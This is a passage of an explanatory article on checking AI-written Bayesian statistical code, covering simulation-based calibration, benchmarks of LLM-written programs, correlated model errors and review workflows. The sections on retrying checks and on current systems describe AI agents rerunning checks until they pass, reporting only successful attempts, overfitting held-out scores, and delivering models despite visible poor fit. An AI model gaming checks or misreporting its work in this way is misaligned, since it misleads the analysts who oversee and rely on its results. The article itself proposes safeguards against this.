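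For the power spectrum, the simplest summary of the data, the two methods nearly agreed on the posterior means, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Their posterior standard deviations were similar on average, but the correlation was only 0.48. The network's uncertainty was therefore about right overall, but it was not a reliable guide to which datasets were more informative. Given both the power spectrum and a second summary, the network often produced posteriors that were too wide, and sometimes wider than with either summary alone.

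The conventional fit is an imperfect standard because it assumes that the summaries are normally distributed. The data passed six tests of that assumption for the power spectrum but failed most of them for the combination, so the comparison of standard deviations is the stronger evidence. The paper also argues that a posterior could be correct for almost all datasets from the prior and still fail at one true value, because a single value has zero probability. That argument seems too strong for a model like this one. Universes with an f_NL of 0 look much like those with an f_NL of 1, so a network that was wrong about the first would also be wrong about some of the second.

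### Local tests for neural posteriors

Several recent methods are designed to find where a network fails. One, described in *Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* (2025), estimates coverage separately for each parameter value. The tester draws many values, simulates one dataset from each, and records whether the reported region contains the true value. A classifier trained on these yes/no results then predicts coverage across the whole range, so the tester doesn't need to simulate hundreds of datasets at every value.

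This method tests at fixed true values, so a correct Bayesian program can fail it because of its prior, as it can fail a recovery study. The method suits confidence regions that are meant to have the right coverage at every parameter value. It shows which parameter values have problems, but an analyst of real data doesn't know the true value.

Chen, Bansal and Scott (2025), in *CoLT*, use a second network to pick, for each dataset, the point in parameter space around which the posterior seems most wrong. The test then ranks the true value's distance from that point among the distances of the posterior draws. If the posterior is correct, the ranks are uniform whichever points the network picks, so the network is trained to make them as uneven as possible. It therefore learns a test quantity that depends on the data.

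CoLT's designers tested it on a posterior concentrated along thin, tree-shaped branches. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.015 to the draws, which moved them slightly off the branches. CoLT detected the error in 87.7% of trials, while a classifier trained to tell true values from posterior draws never detected it. When the noise rose to 0.04, CoLT detected the error in 100% of trials and the classifier in 6.5%. SBC and TARP did a little better than the classifier but far worse than CoLT. The designers chose this example, and it suits a method built to find small local errors. CoLT also tests for errors across all simulated datasets, so a pass doesn't show that the posterior is accurate for the observed dataset.

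Some tests apply to a single observed dataset, including L-C2ST, a local version of the classifier test. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, warns that these tests often need many more simulations and sometimes extra neural networks, which can introduce errors of their own. The astrophysics review adds that they may not be possible in realistic cases. If the likelihood has a formula, a simpler check takes one slow fit instead of thousands of fast ones. An analyst can run an ordinary sampler on the real dataset, check its diagnostics, and compare its posterior with the network's.

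## How have the checks performed on programs written by language models?

Few researchers have measured how well these checks work on AI-written code, and no published study appears to have run SBC on such code with a separately written generator. Two studies from 2026 come closest. Xu and colleagues tested whether a set of checks could find errors in probabilistic programs and help language models repair them. *AI4BayesCode* compared AI-written samplers with established ones.

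### Two hundred tests with planted errors

In a June 2026 preprint, Xu and colleagues built 20 pairs of NumPyro programs. Each pair has a correct program and a faulty one that still compiles, runs and returns draws. The faulty programs cover 14 types of error and ten kinds of model, from linear regression to time series. Xu and colleagues simulated ten datasets for each pair, for a total of 200 tests.

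They call six of the 20 errors *code-visible*, because a competent programmer could spot them in the code without seeing the data. One program fixes the noise in a regression at 0.05 instead of estimating it, and another gives a slope the prior Normal(−20, 0.3). The other 14 are *code-invisible*, because the program is a standard way to carry out the task but doesn't suit the data. One example is a Poisson model fitted to counts that vary more than the model allows.

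A faulty program counted as detected if it failed any of these tests:

- R-hat is below 1.05, and there are no more than 15 divergent transitions.
- No statistic in the posterior predictive check has a p-value below 0.01.
- The average log probability of held-out data is no more than 0.15 below the correct program's.

The table shows how often different combinations of checks flagged a program.

| Checks | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
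|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| SBC alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out predictive density alone | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive checks and sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| The same two, plus SBC | 62% | 2% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and held-out density | 88% | 2% |

The 88% detection rate is an upper bound, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because it relies on a comparison with the correct program, and an analyst who had that program wouldn't need to test the faulty one. Detection fell to 68% when they compared held-out scores with those of a simple classical regression instead, and to 78% when they used the best of a small library of standard models.

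The false-alarm rate would also have been higher if Xu and colleagues had included mixture models and Bayesian neural networks. They left these out because the sampler failed even on the correct versions, which the diagnostics would therefore have flagged.

The full set of checks flagged 93% of the errors that were not visible in the code, which implies that it flagged about 77% of the visible ones. Most of the gap comes from wrong link functions, which were visible in the code but hard to detect in the output. Reading the code and checking its results therefore find different errors. The hardest invisible error to detect was assuming constant variance for a series whose volatility changed over time, which the checks caught in 56% of tests.

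The checks also gave some indication of what was wrong. A simple rule that matched each warning to a likely cause correctly identified the type of error in 61% of the detected cases. When the rule was wrong, it had usually confused two errors that share a symptom. For example, a prior that is too narrow and a Poisson model for overdispersed counts both make the simulated data vary too little.

### Why SBC detected only 5%

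SBC flagged faulty programs no more often than correct ones, so it provided no information on this benchmark. The experiment could hardly have had a different result, because each program was tested on data simulated from its own model. For example, Xu and colleagues tested the regression whose slope prior was Normal(−20, 0.3) on datasets whose true slopes were close to −20, and it passed. The result therefore doesn't show that SBC is useless for AI-written code.

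Only a sampling failure could have produced uneven ranks, and only one of the 20 planted errors, a hierarchical model in centred form, was meant to cause one. In the other 19 cases, the program's posterior was right for its own generator. The result is therefore consistent with the theorem of Modrák and colleagues that, for any wrong posterior, some test quantity exposes it, because the theorem defines a wrong posterior relative to the generator's model.

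A separate generator would have exposed some of the errors. If it drew the slope from Normal(0, 1), for example, nearly every true slope would be above all the posterior draws, so a handful of datasets would be enough to show the error. The fixed noise would be just as obvious, because if the temperature program fixed the noise at 0.05 degrees instead of 2, its 90% intervals would contain the true value only 3% of the time.

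A separate generator might not help with most of the errors that are invisible in the code, because the task descriptions didn't say which distribution the data followed. A tester who read that a hospital wanted to model its daily admissions might well write a Poisson generator, which would agree with the faulty Poisson program. SBC with a separate generator could plausibly have exposed the six errors visible in the code and the centred model, or seven of the 20. The rest are mostly mismatches between the model and the data, which only real data can reveal.

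The benchmark also contains few of the errors that SBC is best at finding. It has no missing Jacobian terms or indexing errors, and every program used NumPyro's samplers rather than hand-written ones. Its two faulty priors are so extreme that predictive checks can catch them.

A less extreme error in a prior could pass the whole set of checks. The temperature program with the prior Normal(0, 0.2), whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 29% of the time, narrowly passes the posterior predictive check when the measurements average 1.2. Its expected held-out score is 0.08 below the correct program's, within the 0.15 allowed, and sampling runs without difficulty. SBC with a separate generator would need about ten datasets to expose the error, because about three of the ten intervals would contain the true value instead of nine.

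### Programs written from scratch

Planted errors may not resemble the ones that language models make, so Xu and colleagues also asked nine models to write programs from short descriptions of nine tasks, with five programs per task. Because they had simulated the data, they could compare each program's held-out score with a correct program's.

| Model | Programs that ran | Misspecified, of those that ran |
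|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 86% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 79% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 15% |

If we also count the programs that didn't run, about 55% of GPT-5.1's programs and 76% of Claude's were usable.

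These rates are less alarming than they look because, as the paper describes the procedure, the models received the task description but not the data. A statistician who had to choose a distribution for hospital admissions without seeing any counts could also pick the Poisson. The most common faults were a wrong likelihood, missing overdispersion and a form of the model that was hard to sample. The first two are often reasonable guesses that turned out to be wrong rather than coding mistakes. An AI analyst that plots the data first might do much better.

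The differences between the models are also uncertain. Claude's 15% is about six programs out of 40, and a model that gets one task wrong is likely to repeat the mistake in all five programs it writes for that task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models by October 2026, so the table doesn't describe the current ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the table doesn't show steady improvement from one generation to the next either.

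### Telling a model that all tests passed

Xu and colleagues then used the checks to guide repairs. They gave 15 language models faulty programs with planted errors and up to three attempts to correct each one. Between attempts, a model received one of three messages:

- **No feedback:** the program may be misspecified, so produce a corrected version.
- **Unit tests:** all checks pass.
- **Diagnostics:** the results of the statistical checks, with a plain-language explanation such as that the model doesn't reproduce the spread of the data.

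All but the weakest models fixed nearly all the code-visible errors, whichever message they received. The table shows how many repairs of code-invisible errors succeeded for five of the stronger models, out of 12 each.

| Model | No feedback | Unit tests | Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
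| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Across all the models, the success rate was 46% with diagnostics, 36% with no feedback and 27% with unit tests. All three differences were statistically significant. The weakest models gained little from the diagnostics. Even when told that the spread was wrong, they couldn't produce a better distribution.

The harm from the unit tests is plausible, since a model that reads "all checks pass" has little reason to change anything. But the "no feedback" message suggested that the program was wrong, which was always true in this experiment, and that hint may explain some of the nine-point gap between the two. The experiment didn't measure whether the same hint would lead an agent to damage a correct program, as it might.

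For the misspecified programs that models had written from scratch, Xu and colleagues compared more kinds of feedback. These are the combined success rates for the seven models they considered capable:

| Feedback | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Diagnostics | 84% |
| Code review by another language model | 71% |
| A general checklist for Bayesian analysis | 63% |
| Summary of the data, with a note that all tests pass | 46% |
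| No feedback | 46% |
| Unit tests | 36% |

The diagnostics' lead over code review is the least certain result here (p = 0.029). The comparison reportedly covers 98 misspecified programs from seven models, but the rates in the earlier table work out to only about 93 from all nine. The 98 therefore probably include repeated runs, which would make the p-values too small. Leaving out the weakest models also favours the diagnostics. GPT-4o-mini repaired 41% of its programs without feedback and only 18% with the diagnostics.

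These results don't show whether SBC would help with repairs. Xu and colleagues found it too computationally demanding for larger models, used it only for detection, and left adding it to the repair loop for future work.

### Comparing AI-written samplers with trusted ones

*AI4BayesCode*, a system built at Columbia University, addresses the faults that the first benchmark hardly covers. Its language model writes each sampler in C++ and revises the code until it passes the system's checks.

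The researchers tested this on 136 models, 120 of them from posteriordb, a public collection of Stan models and data. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one sampler for each model from a description alone, with up to five attempts. The researchers then simulated 100 datasets per model and ran both the new sampler and an established program on each dataset, keeping 20,000 draws from both.

They measured agreement with R-hat. This usually compares several chains from one program, but here it compared a chain from the AI-written sampler with a chain from the established one. If the two posteriors have the same width and their means are d standard deviations apart, then

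R-hat ≈ √(1 + d²/3)

so a value of 1.01 corresponds to a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and 1.05 to a shift of about 0.55. For each model, the researchers took the highest R-hat of any parameter and reported its median over the 100 datasets. This was at most 1.05 for all 136 samplers and at most 1.01 for 135 of them. Three of the 136 had no established program to compare with, so the evidence of agreement covers 133.

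This comparison can detect errors that coverage misses. For measurements that average 1.2, the temperature program with the prior Normal(0, 10) would have an R-hat of about 1.03 against the correct program, even though its 90% intervals have the right coverage. The method's main limitation is that it needs a trusted program for the same model, which an analyst with a new model doesn't have.

The researchers also recorded how often the 95% intervals contained the true values. This coverage was close to 95% for most models, but it was 56% for `mesquite`, a regression that predicts the weight of mesquite bushes, and 58% for a model of Covid-19 deaths. The established programs had the same coverage on both models, so the AI's code is unlikely to be the cause. The true values came from a script written for each model, not from the prior, so even a correct Bayesian program could have poor coverage.

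The median R-hat can hide failures on a minority of datasets. For `hmm_gaussian`, a model that switches between hidden states, it was 1.0004, which suggests almost perfect agreement between the AI-written sampler and the established one. But the AI-written sampler had 96% coverage and the established one 84%, so they must have disagreed on a substantial number of datasets. The AI-written sampler appears to have been the better one here.

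### Switching off the validation

To find out how much the system's checks contributed, the researchers chose 16 of the models and had Claude write five samplers for each. With the checks switched on, all 80 samplers passed. The researchers then repeated the exercise with the checks switched off until the end. Of the 80 new samplers, 43 passed the semantic checks, which look for mistakes in the code. They ran those 43 on simulated data, and 28 also passed the runtime checks.

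The other 52 samplers failed the system's own rules, some of which concern style or efficiency, so they did not necessarily give wrong answers. One rule requires a comment explaining why the code uses a Gibbs update, and another requires efficient matrix calculations for gradients. The researchers ran the comparison with established programs only on the 28 samplers that passed, so nobody knows how many of the rejected ones would have agreed with those programs.

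Another experiment in the supplement suggests that many would have. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write samplers directly, without the system, and required only that the code compile. Fifteen of the same 16 models had an established program to compare with. The median R-hat was below 1.05 for all 15 and below 1.01 for 12. Claude wrote simpler, self-contained code in this experiment, so the comparison isn't exact, but these results are hard to reconcile with a true failure rate of 65%.

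The direct prompts covered all 136 models, and the researchers repeated them with the newer Claude Opus 5:

| How the samplers were written | Models with R-hat of 1.01 or more | Of these, 1.05 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 with *AI4BayesCode* | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7, direct prompt | 23 | 11 |
| Opus 5, direct prompt | 7 | 3 |

Opus 4.7 also failed to produce a working sampler for two statistical models when prompted directly. Most of its bad results came from samplers that hardly moved, like the one for `pilots`, which had an effective sample size of 2. Opus 5 wrote a sampler for `pilots` with an effective sample size of about 13,000 and 97% coverage. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 5 as well, so these results may understate what current language models can do.

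Opus 4.7 failed in a different way on `dogs_hierarchical`, a model of how dogs learn to avoid a shock. Its sampler had an effective sample size of at least 1,522 for every parameter, so it was exploring its posterior reasonably well. But its intervals contained the true values only 36% of the time, compared with 94% for the established program, and R-hat between the two was 1.66. The sampler apparently either drew from the wrong distribution or returned a parameter defined in a different way. Several chains from this sampler alone could have agreed with one another, so detecting the problem required known true values or a trusted program.

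### Errors that survive the checks

*AI4BayesCode* warns that a sampler can pass all of the paper's checks and still contain a silent error. It recommends the system for exploratory work. For confirmatory analyses, it advises users to check the samplers further, if possible against an established program.

Their supplement contains a likely example. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used the system with GPT-5.5, its sampler for `gp_pois_regr`, a regression for counts that follow a smooth curve, passed validation, but its 95% intervals had 80% coverage over 100 datasets, compared with 95% for the established program. The median R-hat was 1.001, so the sampler probably went wrong on only some of the datasets.

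The runtime checks could be stricter with little extra work. They run the sampler on one dataset simulated from the model, so the true parameter values are known, but the published list of checks doesn't include comparing the estimates with those values. The list consists of a brief trial run, R-hat, effective sample size and predictive checks. A sampler fails the predictive checks only if at least two summaries of the data, such as the mean and a quartile, fall outside their 90% intervals.

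The temperature program with `normal(mu, 4)` would usually pass with only a warning. It simulates measurements with a standard deviation of about 4 when the real one is 2, so the standard deviation would fall outside its interval. By rough calculation, though, the mean and both quartiles would fall inside theirs in most datasets. One of the semantic checks covers this kind of mistake, but it depends on reading the code correctly.

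Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025) used a similar set of checks with much weaker models in *RefineStat*. They asked open models with up to 8 billion parameters to write PyMC programs for five standard datasets. Only 10–11% of the programs ran. When their system rejected invalid code during writing and replaced parts of programs that failed the checks, 45–50% ran. These models are now old, so their failure rate is weak evidence about current ones.

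Kanda and colleagues score a program's reliability by counting how many of seven tests it passes, all based on sampler diagnostics and predictive scores. But the example that opens their paper, a program containing `sigma=sigma**2` where it should have `sigma=sigma`, could pass all seven. If the program estimates `sigma` from the data, it can still fit them well with a different value. When the true standard deviation is 2, it will report about 1.41, because 1.41² is about 2. The predictions would barely change, but a parameter recovery study would show the error immediately.

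### Recovery by newer systems

A few recent studies have measured recovery directly. *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling* (2026) tested a team of AI agents on 11 datasets about how drugs move through the body and act on it. One language model wrote the code and another, Llama 3.1 70B, reviewed it. The researchers tried three language models as the code writer. All three chose the correct form of model for every dataset, but their parameter estimates differed. The errors below are percentages of the true value, over 77 parameters.

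| Model that wrote the code | Median error | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0% | 16.2% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.8% | 15.7% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.0% | 2,465% | 140,522% |

The median error would have hidden DeepSeek-V4-Pro's worst failure, which was to overestimate E_max, a drug's greatest possible effect, by a factor of about 1,400. That error alone would give a mean of about 1,825%, so at least one other estimate must also have been far off. E_max is hard to estimate when no dose comes close to producing the full effect, so the code may have been correct and the data too limited. Without intervals, we can't tell from these errors whether the code or the data was at fault.

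*LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) tested whether AI agents could build models of physical devices in Modelica, a simulation language, and fit them to measurements. The analyses weren't Bayesian, but the agents also had to decide whether a fit was good enough. In 138 runs with simulated measurements, they solved the task 85 times. In another 40 runs, they delivered a model that didn't match even the data it had been fitted to. Only six runs produced a model that matched those data but failed on a new experiment.

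Every language model responsible for one of the 40 failures had fitted the data as closely as the noise allowed on another task, so lack of ability doesn't fully explain the failures. The agents' reports show that some didn't compare their statistical model with the data or misjudged the result. At least as many made a comparison that showed a poor fit and delivered the model anyway.

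## How should the checks be run when one AI writes the simulator, the model and the report?

SBC compares the generator with the fitting program, so it can't find a misunderstanding that both contain. If one AI analyst writes both, any misunderstanding in one will probably be in the other too.

Suppose the laboratory's notes give the instrument's noise as "4 (variance)", and the AI analyst takes the 4 for a standard deviation. It makes the same mistake in both its generator, which simulates measurements with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and its Stan program, which contains `normal(mu, 4)`. The ranks are therefore exactly uniform, whichever quantity the tester ranks, and the AI can truthfully report that its program passed SBC. But the real measurements have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so the posterior standard deviation is 0.62 when it should be 0.37. If the measurements average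 1.2 degrees, the program estimates 0.73 instead of 1.03.

### How often two authors make the same mistake

Adding a second author may not expose a mistake, because both authors can misunderstand the same thing. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with human programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, then ran each program on a million inputs. Individual programs rarely failed, but at least two failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, far more than would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

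Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On a second set of questions, most with nine wrong options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

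Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The study also didn't test statistical code, where there are usually more ways to be wrong. But many statistical mistakes come from choosing between two conventions, such as a variance or a standard deviation, so two authors who both choose wrongly make the same mistake.

A mistake in the fitted model can pass SBC only if the generator repeats it exactly, because a different mistake in the generator would also make SBC fail. Suppose a second AI writes the generator, avoids half of the first AI's mistakes, and repeats the exact mistake in 60% of the other cases. Then 30% of the first AI's mistakes would pass SBC, however many datasets the tester simulated.

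Using another company's model may help only a little. On the two sets of questions Kim and colleagues used, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. A stronger second model makes fewer mistakes, but pairs of more accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

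A fresh session with the same model is probably worse. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that one model's programs varied less than its training code, and that changing the prompt or the randomness setting didn't solve this. An AI reviewer has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself.

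### Retrying until the check passes

An AI analyst that can rerun a check without limit will eventually pass it. Suppose a check catches a certain fault 80% of the time. If the AI makes five fresh attempts, each with newly simulated data, the probability that the fault gets through at least once is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

With ten attempts it is 89%. A report that mentions only the successful attempt would look the same as a report on a program that passed on its first attempt.

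Some retrying is reasonable, because a correct program tested five times at the 5% level has a 23% chance of failing at least once. But the tester should pool the ranks from all the runs rather than keep only the run that passed. If a test of the average rank has an 80% chance of detecting a fault in one run, pooling two runs raises that chance to 98%, while accepting a pass on the second attempt lowers it to 64%.

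If the AI changes the program between attempts, the old ranks no longer apply and the check must be rerun on the new version. The AI may also choose its changes just to make the check pass. RefineStat, a system by Kanda and colleagues, responds to failed diagnostics by having the language model rewrite the likelihood and, after a set number of tries, the prior. It repeats this until enough programs pass or its budget runs out, then keeps the one with the best predictive score. A program needs to pass only five of the seven tests, so it can qualify despite divergent transitions and a high R-hat. Rewriting a prior because the sampler had trouble is hard to justify, since the prior should describe what people know about the parameter.

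*AI4BayesCode* tells the AI why each attempt failed, and most of its benchmark models needed fewer than three attempts. These aren't fresh attempts in the sense of the calculation above, because the feedback helps the AI fix real faults. But the feedback also shows the AI what the checks test for, so the report should state the number of attempts.

Predictive scores have the same weakness. In one *AutoStan* experiment, the agent's best model scored 1.401 on held-out data, where lower is better, and the process that generated the data scored 1.404. A model can beat the true process only by luck. In another experiment, the agent added a bend to lines that were truly straight, and its score improved. *AutoStan* attributes both results to mild overfitting from repeated attempts on the same held-out data.

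### What to fix in advance

A person can prevent much of this by writing down the rules before the AI writes any code. For the temperature example, they might be:

| Choice | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) | Seeds 1 to 20 for debugging, and one unused seed for the final run | Choosing a lucky seed |
| Number of simulations | 500 datasets, with 99 independent draws for each | Stopping when the plot looks good |
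| Test quantities | μ and the joint likelihood | Dropping the quantity that failed |
| Threshold | 2.5% for each of the two quantities | Relaxing the limit after a near miss |
| Failed fits | Report them all, and fail the program if there are more than five | Leaving out the datasets that break the program |
| Repeat runs | One, with the ranks pooled | Retrying until a pass |

The AI shouldn't be able to change these rules. In *AutoStan*, the agent could run the scoring script but couldn't read it or open the held-out data. A tester could protect the generator, the final seed and the thresholds in the same way. The agent should run under a separate user account, because if it owned the files it could restore its own access to them.

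The log should record the code version, seed and result of every run, including runs that crashed. In *AutoStan*, the scoring script adds each result to the log, and the agent supplies only a note on what it changed and why. This is safer than having the AI write a summary afterwards, which might leave out failures.

### Making the two implementations more independent

The most reliable way to avoid a shared mistake is for a person to write the generator from the specification, without seeing the fitting program. For the temperature example this takes two lines of Python:

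```
mu = rng.normal(0, 1)
y = rng.normal(mu, 2, size=25)
```

A generator for a hierarchical model with missing data might take a day, though it needs no sampler or Jacobian term.

The specification should use "standard deviation 2 degrees" instead of "noise 4", which a person could misread too. *AI4BayesCode* has the user approve the model's formulas first. In the published example, a note beside an exponential distribution identifies its parameter as a rate. Approval takes the user a few minutes and, if the user reads the formulas, can catch a misreading before it reaches the simulator or the model code.

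Having a second language model write the generator costs almost nothing, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it provides less independence. The second model should receive only the specification, because seeing the first model's code or conversation could lead it to repeat the first model's misunderstanding.

Using trusted software reduces the amount of new code that could be wrong. *AI4BayesCode* supplies ready-made sampling algorithms, so the AI mainly writes the formulas for the particular model. The tester can also run the program on a special case with a known answer. In the temperature example, one hand calculation with the right standard deviation would expose an error that SBC would miss no matter how many times it was run. But many complex models have no such special case.

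If a reference program exists, the tester can compare log densities and gradients with it. *Alchemize*, a project from the consultancy PyMC Labs, does this for AI-written translations of PyMC models into Rust. In the temperature example, the gradient of the log density is

25(ȳ − μ)/σ² − μ

where σ is the standard deviation of a single measurement. When ȳ is 1.2 and μ is 1, this is 0.25 for the correct program and −0.69 for the one that uses 4. The signs differ, so the two programs even disagree about whether the most plausible value of μ is above or below 1.

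Such a comparison takes seconds, but a commenter on the *Alchemize* post objects that agreement on some inputs can't verify a program in general. Another commenter suggests having the language model write one general PyMC-to-Rust translator instead of translating each model separately. Each new model would then also test the translator.

Finally, the tester can plant a known bug to see whether the check catches it. In the temperature example, the tester would change the 2 to a 4 in a copy of the Stan program and run SBC on the copy. With the likelihood as the test quantity, about 20 datasets are usually enough to reveal the bug. If the check still passes, it may have too few simulations or the wrong test quantity, or the generator may be taking its values from the program.

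In the Galileo case study, a tester could plant a bug by changing κ from 1.4 to 1.6. The simulation and the Stan program share one value of κ, so the check would still recover g, which would show that it can't detect a wrong κ. A person should choose the planted bugs, because an AI analyst might choose ones that its own check finds easily.

### What current systems check

Several groups have built AI systems that carry out much of a Bayesian analysis. *AgentBayes* (Farhang, Erickson and colleagues) describes a two-agent system in which one agent explores the data and criticises the fitted models, and the other writes new Stan programs in response. *Multi-Agent Systems for Traceable Bayesian Workflow* (Sun, Gordon and Ge, 2026) presents a team of agents that also records its modelling decisions so that people can trace them afterwards.

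The table compares the checks built into these systems and those from earlier sections.

| System | Main checks | Parameter recovery | SBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoStan* | Held-out predictive density, sampler diagnostics | No | No |
| Farhang and colleagues | Leave-one-out predictive density, sampler diagnostics, posterior predictive checks | No | No |
| Kanda and colleagues | Leave-one-out predictive density, sampler diagnostics | No | No |
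| *AI4BayesCode* | Checks of the code, sampler diagnostics, predictive checks on one simulated dataset | Not among the listed checks | Not among the listed checks |
| Sun and colleagues | Diagnostics, predictive performance | Not mentioned in the abstract | Not mentioned in the abstract |
| Xu and colleagues | Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics, held-out predictive density | No | For detection only, on data from the program under test |

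Leave-one-out predictive density estimates how well a model would predict each observation if the fit had excluded it.

Several of these systems search for a model that fits a dataset, so there may be no specification to test against at the start. Once the agent has settled on a model, the tester can write a generator for it. The *AutoStan* paper does something similar informally. It notes that, on a synthetic dataset, the agent's model found a frequency close to the true value of 1.2 and estimated the share of outliers at about 6%, also close to the truth. But these comparisons appear only in the paper. The agent never saw the true values, and its 56 lines of instructions don't mention simulated data and describe the predictive score as "the only metric".

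Coding agents can also load more detailed instructions as "skills", files that explain how to do a particular kind of task. The *Alchemize* post links to one for PyMC. A commenter there reports testing Claude Opus 4.6 with no help, with a Bayesian workflow skill, and with Gelman and colleagues' *Bayesian workflow* paper. The agent with the skill was best at identifying which model had generated the data, though not by a wide margin. The comment includes no figures, and identifying the right model is different from recovering its parameters.

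The systems' emphasis on real data does have benefits. When Farhang and colleagues ran theirs on a benchmark dataset of radon levels in houses, the first agent noticed that about 2% of the rows gave the floor as 9, while the rest ranged from 0 to 3. It suspected that 9 was a special code, so the system estimated a separate effect for each floor. The expert-written model had treated the 9 as an ordinary number, a problem that no data simulated from that model would have revealed.

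The same agent noticed that uranium levels varied within counties, although they should have been constant. The researchers later found that the people who prepared the benchmark had identified counties by name alone, which merged counties that share a name across states, such as the Franklin Counties. This affected 28.2% of the observations. The agent never found the cause, but added a term to the model to absorb the false variation. A person who knew the cause would have corrected the county codes.

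### A workable order

In reply to criticism of *Alchemize*, one commenter describes how they already work with code pieced together from manuals, case studies and forum posts. Once a model compiles, they simulate data and see whether the fit recovers the true parameters. They may then run SBC, and in a real application they also check the fit to the data and watch for convergence problems. With an AI analyst, the order could be:

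1. The AI explores the real data and proposes a specification. A person approves the formulas, the priors, the units and the quantity that the report will give.
2. A person or a second model writes the generator from the specification. Someone who knows the subject looks at a few simulated datasets.
3. The AI writes the fitting program. The tester compares its log density with a separately written formula at a few points.
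4. The tester runs the analysis on one large simulated dataset and then on about ten of realistic size, including the code that cleans the data.
5. The tester plants two or three bugs and confirms that SBC detects them.
6. The tester freezes the code and runs SBC with the unused seed.
7. The AI fits the real data, and the tester examines the sampler diagnostics and posterior predictive checks. If the real data look unlike most of the simulated datasets, the tester also runs posterior SBC.
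8. A script copies the numbers in the report from the saved results, and lists every run of the checks.

The quick steps come first because they catch many errors before the tester runs hundreds of fits. If the AI changes the fitting program after step 6, the tester should return to step 3 and use a new seed. If the AI changes the model itself, the generator has to change too, starting from the specification. For a quick exploratory analysis, it may be enough to stop after step 4 and then fit the real data.

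The tester can automate much of this, but not every decision. Poor sampler diagnostics can mean that the code is wrong or that the data can't determine a parameter, and *AI4BayesCode* describes automatically distinguishing the two as an open problem.

### What a human reviewer should read

Reading all of the AI's code may be impractical. In *AI4BayesCode*'s published example, the user's one-sentence description of a regression becomes 33 kilobytes of C++ (about the length of a 5,000-word article) and 17 kilobytes of R. The complete Stan program for the temperature example is nine lines. An analyst who expects someone to review the work therefore has good reason to ask for a short program in an established language.

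The reviewer should first compare the specification with the original question, then read these parts of the code line by line:

- the generator, which is usually short
- the priors and the likelihood in the fitting program
- the code that cleans and merges the data, with the number of rows before and after each step
- the lines that turn posterior draws into the reported result.

The reviewer should also read the log to see how many runs failed and whether the AI changed the program after the last SBC run. The reviewer can usually check the plotting code later, since a mistake there doesn't change the estimates.

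Reviewing is easier when there is something to compare against. Carpenter had Claude Opus 4.7 adapt Stan's calculation of effective sample size to chains of unequal length. He says it was very easy to check that the result matched Stan's existing version, and he only had to adjust the style of the output.

*AutoStan* suggests that people who don't read Stan fluently can ask the agent to explain the model in words. This could help if the explanation includes numbers. A physicist who reads that single measurements vary by 4 degrees may object that the instrument is more precise than that. But the explanation comes from the AI that wrote the program, so it may describe what the AI meant to write rather than what the program does.

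### The dispute over delegating the work

Statisticians disagree about how much of this work to hand over to AI. Carpenter presented *Alchemize* as a way for AI agents to carry out the steps that make Bayesian computation more reliable. The first commenter replied that the answer to unreliability is human understanding, and accused him of helping to destroy science.

Carpenter answered that he combines language models with human understanding, and that these models do no more harm to science than calculators or spreadsheets did to mathematics. Someone else compared them to the photocopier, which spared researchers from copying out notes by hand. That person conceded that people lost a lot when they stopped copying by hand, but thought the change was worthwhile. A data scientist who fits statistical models of this kind a couple of times a year said that an AI had taken over all the messy overhead,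 but that they couldn't trust it to do everything without review.

The discussion of *AutoStan* on Stan's forum was calmer. One user, whom the author calls Aki, writes and edits Stan code with Claude but doesn't fully automate the process. He wants to see the scores of the intermediate models, and would probably supply more context and specify some components to test. He thinks agents can speed up the search for a model, but warns that they "do make silly things", so users need to understand what they produce. *AutoStan*'s author agreed, and pointed out that with Stan people can at least see what the agent is doing. Another user had some success asking agents for open-ended posterior predictive checks to find weaknesses in a model.

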